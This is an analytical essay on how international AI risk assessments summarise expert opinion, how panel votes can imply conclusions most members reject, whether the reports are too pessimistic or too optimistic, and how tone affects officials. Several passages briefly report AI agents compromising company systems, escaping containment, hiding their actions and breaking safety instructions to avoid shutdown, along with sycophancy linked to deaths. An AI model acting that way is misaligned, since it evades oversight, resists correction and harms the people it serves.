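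The survey also has weaknesses. About 15% of the people contacted took part, and they may not be typical of the rest. Publishing at an AI conference does not make someone an expert on the risk of extinction. The median answer was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. This suggests that the wording of the questions affected people's answers. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in AI. Critics can at least find and dispute its figures. The next section considers whether those figures are closer to the truth than the assessments' wording.

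### One set of opinions, three averages

Even a numerical summary can hide a minority view. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of some AI catastrophe, and seven put it at 1%, two at 10% and one at 50%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With ten experts, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 1%, so the median is 1%.

The mean adds up the probabilities p₁ to pₙ and divides by the number of experts, n:

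mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (7 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.10 + 0.50) / 10 = 0.077, or 7.7%.

A third method averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. The method takes the natural logarithm of each expert's odds, averages the results and converts the average, L, back into a probability:

L = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), and pooled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

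The log-odds are about −4.60 for each of the seven experts at 1%, −2.20 for each of the two at 10%, and 0 for the expert at 50%. Their average is −3.66, which converts to about 2.5%.

A panel could therefore report 1%, 2.5% or 7.7% from the same ten answers, and "some experts think the risk is substantial" would fit all three. A government that multiplied the probability by the expected damage would get a figure almost eight times as large if it used the mean instead of the median.

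The median shows the least about the minority's views. The next table shows how much each summary changes if the most worried expert gives a different answer and the other nine keep theirs.

| Answer of the most worried expert | Median | Average of log-odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.9% | 12.6% |

The median stays at 1% whether this expert agrees with the majority or is almost certain of catastrophe. The mean changes a lot with this expert's estimate, and in the original example the estimate of 50% accounts for 5 of the mean's 7.7 percentage points. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust the mean if the expert has misunderstood the question, but to prefer it if the expert knows something the others don't.

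Averaging the log-odds is very sensitive to extreme sceptics. If one of the seven experts at 1% changed their answer to one in a million, the pooled probability would fall from 2.5% to 1.0%, while the mean would fall only from 7.7% to 7.6%. If any expert answered zero, the pooled probability would also be zero.

The mean doesn't clearly show the minority either. Ten experts who all answered 7.7% would produce the same mean, yet nobody in the example gave an answer close to that. The safest way to report these opinions is to list them: "Of ten experts, seven put the risk at 1%, two at 10% and one at 50%." This is little longer than a vague sentence and lets readers calculate whichever average they prefer. With hundreds of respondents, a small chart or a few percentiles would work instead.

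### How a panel can imply what most of its members reject

So far, each expert has answered a single question. Assessments usually combine several claims, which creates a problem that better vocabulary cannot solve.

Suppose a panel of nine considers two statements, that AI systems will soon have a dangerous capability and that safeguards will lag behind. Anyone who accepts both should conclude that the capability will arrive before the safeguards for it. The members' views are as follows.

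| Members | Is the capability coming? | Will safeguards lag? | Will the capability arrive before the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

If the panel votes on each sentence separately, a majority of six approves each of the two statements. Readers combine the statements and conclude that the panel expects a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. But six of the nine members reject this conclusion, even though every member has been consistent and the vote count is correct.

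The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, the discursive dilemma, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). They proved that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, counts all members equally, and decides each statement in the same way from the members' judgements on it.

A panel therefore has to either vote on the two statements and accept whatever follows from them, even if most members reject it, or vote on the conclusion directly. In a direct vote, the nine members would reject the conclusion while a majority still supported each of the reasons for it, and the panel would have difficulty explaining its position.

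The example resembles how the AI assessments discuss loss of control. The interim Safety Report lists as key questions whether sufficiently capable AI agents will arrive in the medium term and whether safety and governance solutions will be ready in time. The executive summary from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns about the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk. The panel's web page for the preliminary report shortens the central warning to the claim that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities.

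There is no evidence that most of the UN panel's members reject this warning, but the panel's procedures could allow the problem to arise. Seven working groups drafted the report, with AI's capabilities and its governance under separate headings, and Bengio described keeping to points on which a "sufficient majority" agreed. The final go/no-go on the whole text gave members a chance to notice a combined conclusion they disagreed with, but they would be more likely to miss one that the text only implied.

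The more steps an argument has, the greater the danger that a majority of a panel will accept each step even though no member accepts them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy the systems where they can do damage. On a panel of nine, a different group of six could expect each condition to be met, with no member expecting all three.

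A larger majority for each statement would prevent this. If a panel has n members, and a of them accept one statement and b accept another, at least a + b − n must accept both. In a panel of nine, majorities of six guarantee only three people who accept both, but majorities of seven guarantee five, which is a majority of the panel. On the forty-member UN panel, a "sufficient majority" would have to be at least 31 members to guarantee that a majority accepted both statements in a pair, and at least 34 to guarantee that a majority accepted all three statements in a set of three.

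Asking members for probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose "yes" in the table means 90% and "no" means 10%, and each member treats the two questions as independent. The median answer to each question is then 90%, and multiplying the medians gives an 81% chance that both statements are true. But if the panel asked members for the probability that both are true, three would answer 81% and six would answer 9%, so the median would be 9%.

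A panel can check for this problem by asking its members about the combined conclusion as well as its parts. If the answers conflict, it can publish the counts, for example, that six of nine members expect the capability, six expect safeguards to lag, and three expect both.

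## Are the assessments too pessimistic or too optimistic?

The AI assessments have underestimated what AI can do. Within two years, AI systems exceeded several of the limits described in the Safety Report. It is much less clear whether the assessments exaggerate or understate harm, because they made few checkable predictions about it, and the worst outcomes they describe would probably happen only once.

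### Findings, selection and tone

A critic who calls an assessment too pessimistic may think it overstates the risks, covers too many risks and too few benefits, or is worded more gloomily than its findings justify. A critic who calls it too optimistic could mean the reverse of any of these.

Suppose an assessment states that AI has raised the annual chance of a major cyberattack on a country's hospitals from 1% to 3% (invented figures). A critic who thinks the chance has risen only to 1.2% disputes the finding. Another might accept the 3% but object to the selection of topics, complaining that the assessment ignores the software flaws that AI has helped to fix. A third might object to the tone, saying that the heading "Risk to hospitals triples" is accurate but alarming, since 97 years in 100 would still pass without an attack.

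Better data could settle the dispute over the finding. The complaint about selection depends on what the assessment was supposed to cover, and the complaint about tone depends on how people read it, which can vary widely. Reuters' story on the UN panel's preliminary report led with the risk of catastrophe, and The Express Tribune ran it as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). On the same day, Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, reported on the technology site Engadget that the panel considered AI "neither inherently good nor bad".

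Ciarán Seoighe objected mainly to the tone of the interim Safety Report, as Richard Tol did to the tone of the IPCC summary. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected mostly to which risks the UN panel's report emphasized. They wanted it to put less weight on catastrophic risk and more on existing harms. On that view, the report is too pessimistic about some risks and too optimistic about others.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a different complaint about selection, arguing that the January 2025 Safety Report focuses mainly on technical ways of reducing risk. The paper draws on system safety, an engineering tradition that also studies the organisations and rules around a machine. This tradition separates reliability from safety, because a chatbot that gives the same dangerous medical advice every time is reliable but unsafe. If the paper is right, the Safety Report may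 be too optimistic about what technical fixes can achieve, even if it describes each fix accurately.

### The case that the assessments are too pessimistic

Two prominent sceptics about extreme AI risk helped produce the Safety Report. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University was in the writing group for the January 2025 edition. His colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser on the interim edition and both full editions.

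Kapoor argues that an assessment should measure the risk AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, gives his example. In 2023, a class at MIT showed that malicious actors could use a language model to help create a bioweapon, but all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. Kapoor calls the added danger the marginal risk:

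marginal risk = P(harm with AI) − P(harm with existing tools only).

If 40 in 10,000 would-be attackers succeed with AI and 39 succeed without it, an assessment that reports only the first figure makes AI look far more dangerous than it is.

This dispute is about findings, and Kapoor partly won it. The UK Government's January 2025 edition reports a "high-level consensus" that assessors should compare the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of alternatives such as closed models and other technologies. Kapoor led the section on these models.

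Measuring marginal risk, which means comparing AI with existing tools, can also make AI look more dangerous. The same edition describes experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. In response, one AI company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium".

The method also has a weakness when the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last. Each release looks like a small change, but after ten releases the chance of success is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10). An assessor would need to compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, as well as the moving one.

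Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues more broadly that AI is an important but "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, which would give societies time to adapt. They also expect people to keep control of AI with fairly ordinary measures such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

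Some evidence from 2026 does not fit this picture well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas electricity took decades to reach most households. But a person can start using a chatbot much more easily than a hospital can reorganise around one, and the panel's report distinguishes access to AI from adoption by organisations and from the later economic effects.

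The incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents compromised systems at two companies, is a more serious problem for the argument. Slow adoption can't protect anyone from a system that causes damage before its developer releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that better security, which is how people usually deal with problems in normal technologies, would have prevented it.

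Industry groups have mostly complained about how experts and topics are selected. Before the UN panel existed, the CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked for experts with "pro-innovation" views on AI governance, company representatives on the panel, and a discussion of AI's "vast positive opportunities" alongside its risks. It got much of this, since several panel members work for technology companies and the report covers both benefits and risks. The request doesn't show that any assessment overstated a risk, and the panel had not yet assessed any risks when the CCIA made it.

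The Safety Report is more open to the complaint that it ignores AI's benefits, because it deliberately leaves most of them out. The January 2025 edition calls the benefits "vast" and notes that policymakers need to consider both benefits and risks. That is a fair reply as long as policymakers have another document that covers the benefits equally well.

*UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), an AFP story carried by New Vision, quotes UN panel member Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind as saying in September 2026 that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Chen (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, an article in China's *Global Times*, explains that she was responding to predictions of extinction by people who had recently left AI companies. Her complaint was about the tone of the public debate rather than the panel's own report.

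Some people also suspect that the views of the Chair, Bengio, make the Safety Report more pessimistic. He answered sceptics in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024, about seven months after he began chairing the report. Publishing an opinion is not evidence that the report is biased, and the people around him disagreed with one another. Kapoor told Ali that the report was valuable because it found common ground among experts with "wildly different opinions".

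### The case that the assessments are too optimistic

The people most pessimistic about AI have argued mainly about AI itself rather than about the assessments. Several of them helped write or advise on the assessments, so readers can compare the assessments with what these people say elsewhere.

Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. The report's phrase "sufficiently likely" to merit attention fits that estimate, but it would also fit one a hundred times lower. If Hinton is right, the wording isn't false, but it badly understates the danger.

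In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, Bengio told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". He said that leading AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". The preliminary report he co-chaired is milder than the speech, but mainly in tone. It similarly finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.

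Maria Ressa, his co-chair, came closest to calling the report too mild when she described it as the floor of the panel's concern. She has also rejected the most extreme language. Chen reports that she thinks people have treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing at all, and that the truth is more complicated.

Others have given much more severe warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, said in early September that AI developers believe the technology will lead to human extinction by 2030. Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July, said that humanity may no longer be able to avoid being wiped out. If either is right, both assessments greatly understate the risk.

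Coxon's claim about what developers believe is hard to reconcile with the median of 5% in the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, although that survey covered published researchers rather than company staff. At the opposite extreme, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0%. Neither claim comes with a method that an assessment could use.

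Bengio has given the best short defence of the assessments' milder wording. At the same event as Barral, he distinguished what scientists know about AI risk from what they can reasonably infer, and said that experts disagree about the inferences. A consensus text can state what is known as fact but has to report the inferences as disputed, whereas Bengio can give his own inferences in a speech.

Bengio also complained, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, that the media and the public pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. The UN panel's report does have a section on the concentration of AI development in a few firms and countries.

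The table shows what each critic mainly disputes.

| Critic | Direction | Main complaint | Aimed at an AI assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor, on marginal risk | Too pessimistic | Findings | Partly; he also helped to write one |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, on normal technology | Too pessimistic | Findings | No, at predictions of superintelligence |
| CCIA | Too pessimistic | Selection | Yes, before the panel existed |
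| Seoighe | Too pessimistic | Tone, and some selection | Yes |
| Barral | Too pessimistic | Tone | No, at public predictions of extinction |
| Tucker and colleagues | Both | Selection | Yes |
| *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* | Mostly too optimistic | Selection | Yes |
| Ressa | Too optimistic | Findings | Yes, as co-chair |
| Hinton, Coxon and Chughtai | Too optimistic, by implication | Findings | No |

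### Why agreement may favour mild statements

Climate science offers some evidence that expert panels tend to understate risks. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, argued that the IPCC's search for agreement could hide the more extreme possibilities from policymakers. Its main example was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but these figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a number.

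The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a range with a firm upper end is easier to remember than the caveat beside it. In 2021, with a better understanding of ice sheets, the IPCC gave a likely range of about 28 to 101 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 across its scenarios. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres under very high emissions. The earlier and later ranges cover different periods and scenarios, so they are not directly comparable, but the later upper end is clearly higher.

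In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer reviewed studies that compared past projections with later observations. They found that scientists had underpredicted at least some important effects of warming more often than they had overpredicted them. In one comparison, sea level since 1990 had risen close to the top of the IPCC's projected range. They called this tendency to underpredict "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it partly to scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion. A scientist may seem unscientific for sounding too dramatic but is seldom penalised for sounding too cautious.

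The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming, because Brysse and colleagues discussed a limited set of cases and the IPCC has also overstated some changes. Its 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 1990, the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate since then has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the IPCC had assumed.

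Seeking consensus can also lower an estimate, even when no one is being timid. The ten experts in the previous section's example gave an average of 7.7%. If their panel drops the highest answer (50%) and one of the lowest (1%) to reach a text that everyone can accept, the average of the remaining eight is about 3.3%. The panel removed one answer from each end, but the average fell because the high answer was much further from the middle. The same procedure would raise the estimate if most experts were very worried and a few were not.

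Research moves faster than the assessments can, which probably matters more for AI than scientific restraint does. The January 2025 Safety Report considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model between that date and the report's publication, so the text was already out of date when it came out and understated what AI could do. Bengio added a note at the front saying that the model had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought "out of reach".

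The comparison with climate science has limits. Climate scientists had well-tested physics and decades of measurements, and later measurements showed that their panels had understated some quantities. The probability of losing control of AI can't be measured this way. People who worry about AI risk may also be more likely to study it and join an assessment, which could lead a panel to overstate the risk. The least-drama argument is a good reason to expect AI panels to be slow to report bad news, but it isn't evidence that the bad news is true.

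### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments warn that governments may have to act before they have strong evidence. The UK Government's January 2025 edition calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on weak evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait, a risk may arrive before they are ready. The edition's example is cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

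A simple model shows when waiting is a mistake. Let p be the probability that a risk is real. Acting now costs C. If the government waits and the risk is real, it has to pay C later anyway and also suffers extra damage L from the delay. If the risk isn't real, waiting costs nothing. Acting now is cheaper on average when

C < p × (C + L), which means p > C / (C + L).

If the extra damage from acting late would be 20 times the cost of acting, the government should act when the risk is more than about 5% likely. If the extra damage would only equal the cost of acting, the government should act only when the risk is more likely than not. Two ministers who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about policy if one expects late action to be disastrous and the other expects it to be merely inconvenient.

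The model assumes that early action works. If it prevented only a quarter of the extra damage in the first example, the threshold would rise from about 5% to about 17%. This matters because early measures for a technology nobody fully understands may well be poorly aimed.

The dilemma doesn't show that any risk is large. Anyone who assumes a large enough L can justify action against almost anything, which is why sceptics distrust the argument. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help under many views of AI's future, such as collecting better evidence and making societies more resilient. The January 2025 edition describes a related approach, in which companies and governments decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which safeguards. Both approaches lower C, so early action is worthwhile at a lower probability.

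The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable". Its suggested responses include harder tests, better tools for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. These would help much more with harms that build up gradually than with harms that arrive suddenly.

### Checking old statements against 2026

The 2024 and 2025 editions contain few firm predictions but many statements about AI's limits. The table compares six statements with the situation in 2026.

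| Statement | Edition | Position in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot independently carry out long projects, such as multi-day programming | January 2025 | Leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | True at first, soon too low |
| AI cannot consistently avoid false statements | January 2025; similar in May 2024 | Factual accuracy is still a listed limitation | Held |
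| There is no substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks | May 2024 | Agents compromised systems at two companies | True at first, soon too low |
| Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely"; others expect very rapid progress | May 2024 | Progress is rapid and in some areas accelerating | The slowdown view was too low |
| On recent trends, some models will use about 40 to 100 times the training compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026 | May 2024; about 100 times in January 2025 | Leading developers rarely publish the figures | Undecidable so far |
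| Many economists think new jobs could offset those lost | Both | Studies from different countries conflict | Undecidable so far |

The statement about long projects soon became outdated. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the best model had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of tasks models could complete at this rate doubled every four to seven months. If that growth continued, the length would rise from one hour in March 2025 to between 8 and 38 hours by December 2026, or roughly one to five working days. The panel still listed complex, multi-step projects among AI's limitations in July 2026, so agents could attempt such projects before they could complete them reliably.

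Bengio's interim edition listed three things AI could not do: household robotics, reliably avoiding false statements, and "developing entirely novel complex ideas". The January 2025 edition kept the first two and replaced the third with long projects. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still described interaction with physical systems and factual accuracy as weaknesses.

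The statement about cybersecurity described the evidence available in May 2024 and was probably correct. By January 2025, the Safety Report described AI systems that could handle cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity. In his Security Council speech, Bengio described agents that had escaped containment and "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks". A government that used the 2024 statement to plan for the next two years would have prepared for the wrong threats.

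The interim edition avoided being wrong about the pace of progress by including every possibility. Those who expected a slowdown were wrong about the next two years. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026. The best score on FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Models sometimes memorise test answers that were in their training data, so these scores may overstate their ability, but memorisation is very unlikely to explain the whole trend.

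The projection about compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, simply extended a trend. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and three more years at that rate gives 4³, or 64 times, which is within the projected range of 40 to 100. Outsiders would need figures that companies mostly keep private to check the projection.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. The UN panel reports that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The American figure might be an early sign of wider losses, or it might reflect something specific to young American workers. The 2026 Safety Report also found it too soon for a definitive assessment, according to Computer Weekly.

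None of the six statements proved too high, but this is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems. A statement that AI can't yet do something can become too low as AI progresses, but not too high. Testing whether the assessments exaggerate would require dated predictions of harm, such as "AI will cause an attack of this size by 2027". The editions contain almost none, so the check would have missed most exaggerations about harm.

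It also can't detect harms missing from an assessment. The January 2025 edition lists well-established harms such as scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations, but not psychological harm to people who use chatbots. In 2026, the UN panel linked sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to reinforce what users already believe, to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. Here the earlier assessment was too optimistic about an ordinary product already in wide use, rather than a frontier capability.

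### Why faster progress does not settle the argument about harm

Pessimists about AI risk generally expected fast progress, and they were right about that. But they also argue that more capable AI will lead to more harm, which depends on how AI is deployed and how people respond to it as well. Computer Weekly quotes the 2026 Safety Report's point that the social impact of AI "also depends on how and where systems are deployed".

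For accidents, a rough calculation is

expected harm = number of uses × chance of a serious failure per use × damage per failure.

If people use AI agents ten times as often and each use is a tenth as likely to go badly wrong, the expected harm is unchanged. If the failure rate falls only by half, the expected harm is five times as large. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people also trust it with more important work, and benchmark scores don't show which effect is larger.

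Harm from deliberate misuse is similarly complicated to estimate, because the same skills help attackers and defenders. In January 2025, the Safety Report found that AI's cyber skills were advancing significantly, but it was unclear whether this would favour attackers or defenders. Any estimate of harm also has to account for safeguards. The UN panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, although the developers set these thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

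The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence for optimism. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% over ten years, spread evenly, and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. The pessimist would expect two years to pass without a catastrophe about 98% of the time, and the optimist almost 100% of the time. After two such years, an observer who began by thinking each was equally likely to be right should raise the optimist's probability of being right from 50% to only about 50.5%.

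Surveys have the same limitation. The figures from Grace and colleagues are clearer than "some experts", but nobody can yet show that they are more accurate. Researchers' forecasts of AI's capabilities have been easier to compare, and they have been unstable. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060, but a year later that date had moved to 2047, so respondents' views of AI's dangers may be just as unsettled.

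The events of 2026 give some support to the pessimists' more specific claims. Pessimists had warned that agents might evade restrictions and hide what they were doing, and agents have now done both outside carefully designed experiments. This should raise anyone's estimate of how often AI systems will misbehave. It is weaker evidence about whether people could regain control, because in this case they did.

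### What "balanced" means

Just after the UN General Assembly appointed the panel, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "less hype, less fear", according to SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). In its preliminary report, the panel promises a balanced analysis, which it defines as evaluating empirical data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism".

This definition is sensible in one respect, because it doesn't require equal space for good and bad news. If the evidence showed that AI was mostly harmful, a balanced report could say so. But the word "undue" doesn't specify how much pessimism is warranted. A reader can't judge that without some idea of how large the risk is, which the report is supposed to explain.

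The definition also refers only to empirical data. The panel has plenty of data on benchmark scores and some on jobs, but very little on severe loss of control, which has not happened. Most of the disagreement about that risk is over what to infer from laboratory tests and a few incidents. Two people could evaluate the same data without bias and still draw very different conclusions. The definition doesn't cover the choice of topics either. The panel says it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but doesn't explain how it chose them.

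Even without knowing the true risk, readers can judge some aspects of an assessment's balance, such as whether it uses the same standard of evidence for benefits as for dangers. The UN panel's executive summary does fairly well on this. It supports its claims about benefits with measured results, such as the more than 3 million researchers who use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. It supports its concerns about control with tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Its broadest claims about both benefits and dangers are much vaguer. It describes AI's potential benefits as "enormous" and says some outcomes may be "catastrophic", but gives no probability for either.

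Readers can also check many predictions together. If a panel gave each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten should happen. If thirty happened, the panel's estimates were too low, and if none did, they were too high. This works for frequent, modest events such as new capabilities or reported cyberattacks. It can't be used to score an estimate of human extinction, which could happen only once, but a panel with a good record on smaller questions would deserve more trust on extinction.

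Even an unbiased estimate doesn't make the harm from understating a risk equal to the harm from overstating it. If a panel understates a severe risk, people may die who could have been protected, but overstating it may delay a useful medical tool, and some patients may die as a result. A panel that quietly raised its estimates to be safe would be making that trade-off for governments without telling them. Publishing its best estimate with a range, and letting governments decide how cautious to be, would be more useful.

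## Does the tone of an assessment change what policymakers do?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials act differently when the same findings about AI risk are presented in a bleak tone rather than a calmer one. So Ciarán Seoighe's worry that overly negative language could weaken the Safety Report's influence on policymakers remains untested. Related research suggests that frightening messages seldom backfire and persuade better when they also explain what the reader can do. But most of this research was on students and other members of the public, and officials sometimes react differently.

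### The claim and its opposite

A bleak tone can undermine an assessment only if it leads officials to a conclusion that the findings don't support, either that nothing will help or that the authors are exaggerating. Officials must then give the report less weight, and that must change a decision.

A warning can lead officials to almost opposite conclusions. One who decides that nothing will help has believed it too readily, while one who suspects exaggeration has not believed it enough. Examples of successful safeguards might encourage the first official without persuading the second, and more evidence of danger might persuade the second but discourage the first even further.

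A report's tone can also change what many officials believe while changing what only a few of them do. In an invented example, 1,000 officials read a bleak report. Its tone leads 200 of them to a wrong conclusion, 100 of those discount the report, and ten of those would otherwise have acted on it. Those ten could matter a great deal if one of them is a prime minister, but a study that measures only beliefs could not detect the change in what they did.

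*Nature* made a related complaint about attention in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. It wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" but that serious discussion of actual risks is.

Campaigners who use alarming messages believe that alarm gets attention and action. In September 2024, the campaign group ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and asking them to support a public statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI, reports that 126 of the first 140 briefings were for parliamentarians themselves, not just their staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 members of the UK's national and devolved legislatures had signed by May 2026, and puts the group's conversion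 rate at about 48.5%.

Alarm did not stop these politicians from acting. But politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more receptive than their colleagues, and no comparison group heard a calmer briefing. ControlAI also gave them something quick and specific to do, which may have mattered as much as the warning, and a signature is much easier to obtain than a law.

### Experiments on officials

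The largest experiment on how officials respond to messages about AI took place in the United States in late 2021. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office randomly received a story about AI, expert information, or only background on the think tank. Each email emphasised either technological competition or ethical implications, which made six versions. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar.

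Compared with the background email, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 3 in 100 offices had responded to the background email, for example, a 34% increase would bring this to about 4 in 100. The ethical and economic versions did equally well.

One of the stories, described in Schiff and Schiff (2024), *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Legislators were evidently willing to read about AI's harms, which is mild evidence that negative material doesn't put them off. But the experiment did not compare a gloomy story with a hopeful one, and a click shows interest rather than agreement. The experiment also predates ChatGPT. Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, but Schiff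 asks in *How new issues become polarized* whether it will stay that way. A legislator who already follows a party line on AI may respond differently to the same email.

An experiment on childcare policy had less encouraging results for people who use stories to persuade. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) invited nearly 7,400 state and territorial legislators to take part and analysed 623 responses. Some legislators read a story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who could not find affordable childcare. Others read a plain argument for the same policies, the story and argument together, or nothing.

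Legislators who read the story rated their intention to promote the policies 0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who read nothing, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The story had no clear effect on their support for the policies. The drop in intention was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the researchers tested several outcomes, so it may have been chance. But the same story had increased support among the general public in a separate study that autumn. Perhaps legislators had already debated childcare and were more suspicious of a moving story. Officials who read about AI risk for a living might similarly resist dramatic language that persuades newspaper readers.

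Officials may discount a report whatever its tone. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries, over half of them climate negotiators. They asked the policymakers to estimate the probability of different amounts of warming by 2100, and then tested how they responded to climate models' projections (*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, 2017).

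One way to express how much a reader trusts a report is the share of the distance they move towards its estimate:

weight = (belief after reading − belief before) / (report's estimate − belief before).

Suppose a minister puts the chance of a serious AI accident at 2%, reads a report that puts it at 10%, and settles on 4%. The minister has moved 2 of the 8 percentage points between the two estimates, so the report has a weight of 25% and the minister's earlier belief has a weight of 75%.

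Bosetti and colleagues found that the policymakers in Paris similarly gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. European MBA students, who started with similar beliefs, moved closer to the forecasts. Showing the estimates of individual climate models as well as the overall range made the policymakers less resistant but made no difference to the students. How a finding is presented can therefore affect officials even when it doesn't affect other educated readers. The experiment varied the amount of detail, though, not how gloomy the forecasts sounded.

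Policymakers may also give more weight to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, showed the results of development programmes to policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers. The participants changed their beliefs more when the results were better than they had expected, and paid fairly little attention to confidence intervals. If officials treat AI risk the same way, they will discount warnings somewhat, even calmly worded ones. But people may want a programme to succeed because they work on it, which is a different motive from wanting a danger to be small.

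Officials are sometimes no harder to persuade than the public. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* compared how legislators and the public learned from expert research on the costs of policy proposals, and found that they learned in largely similar ways. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased at first but improved when they received the research.

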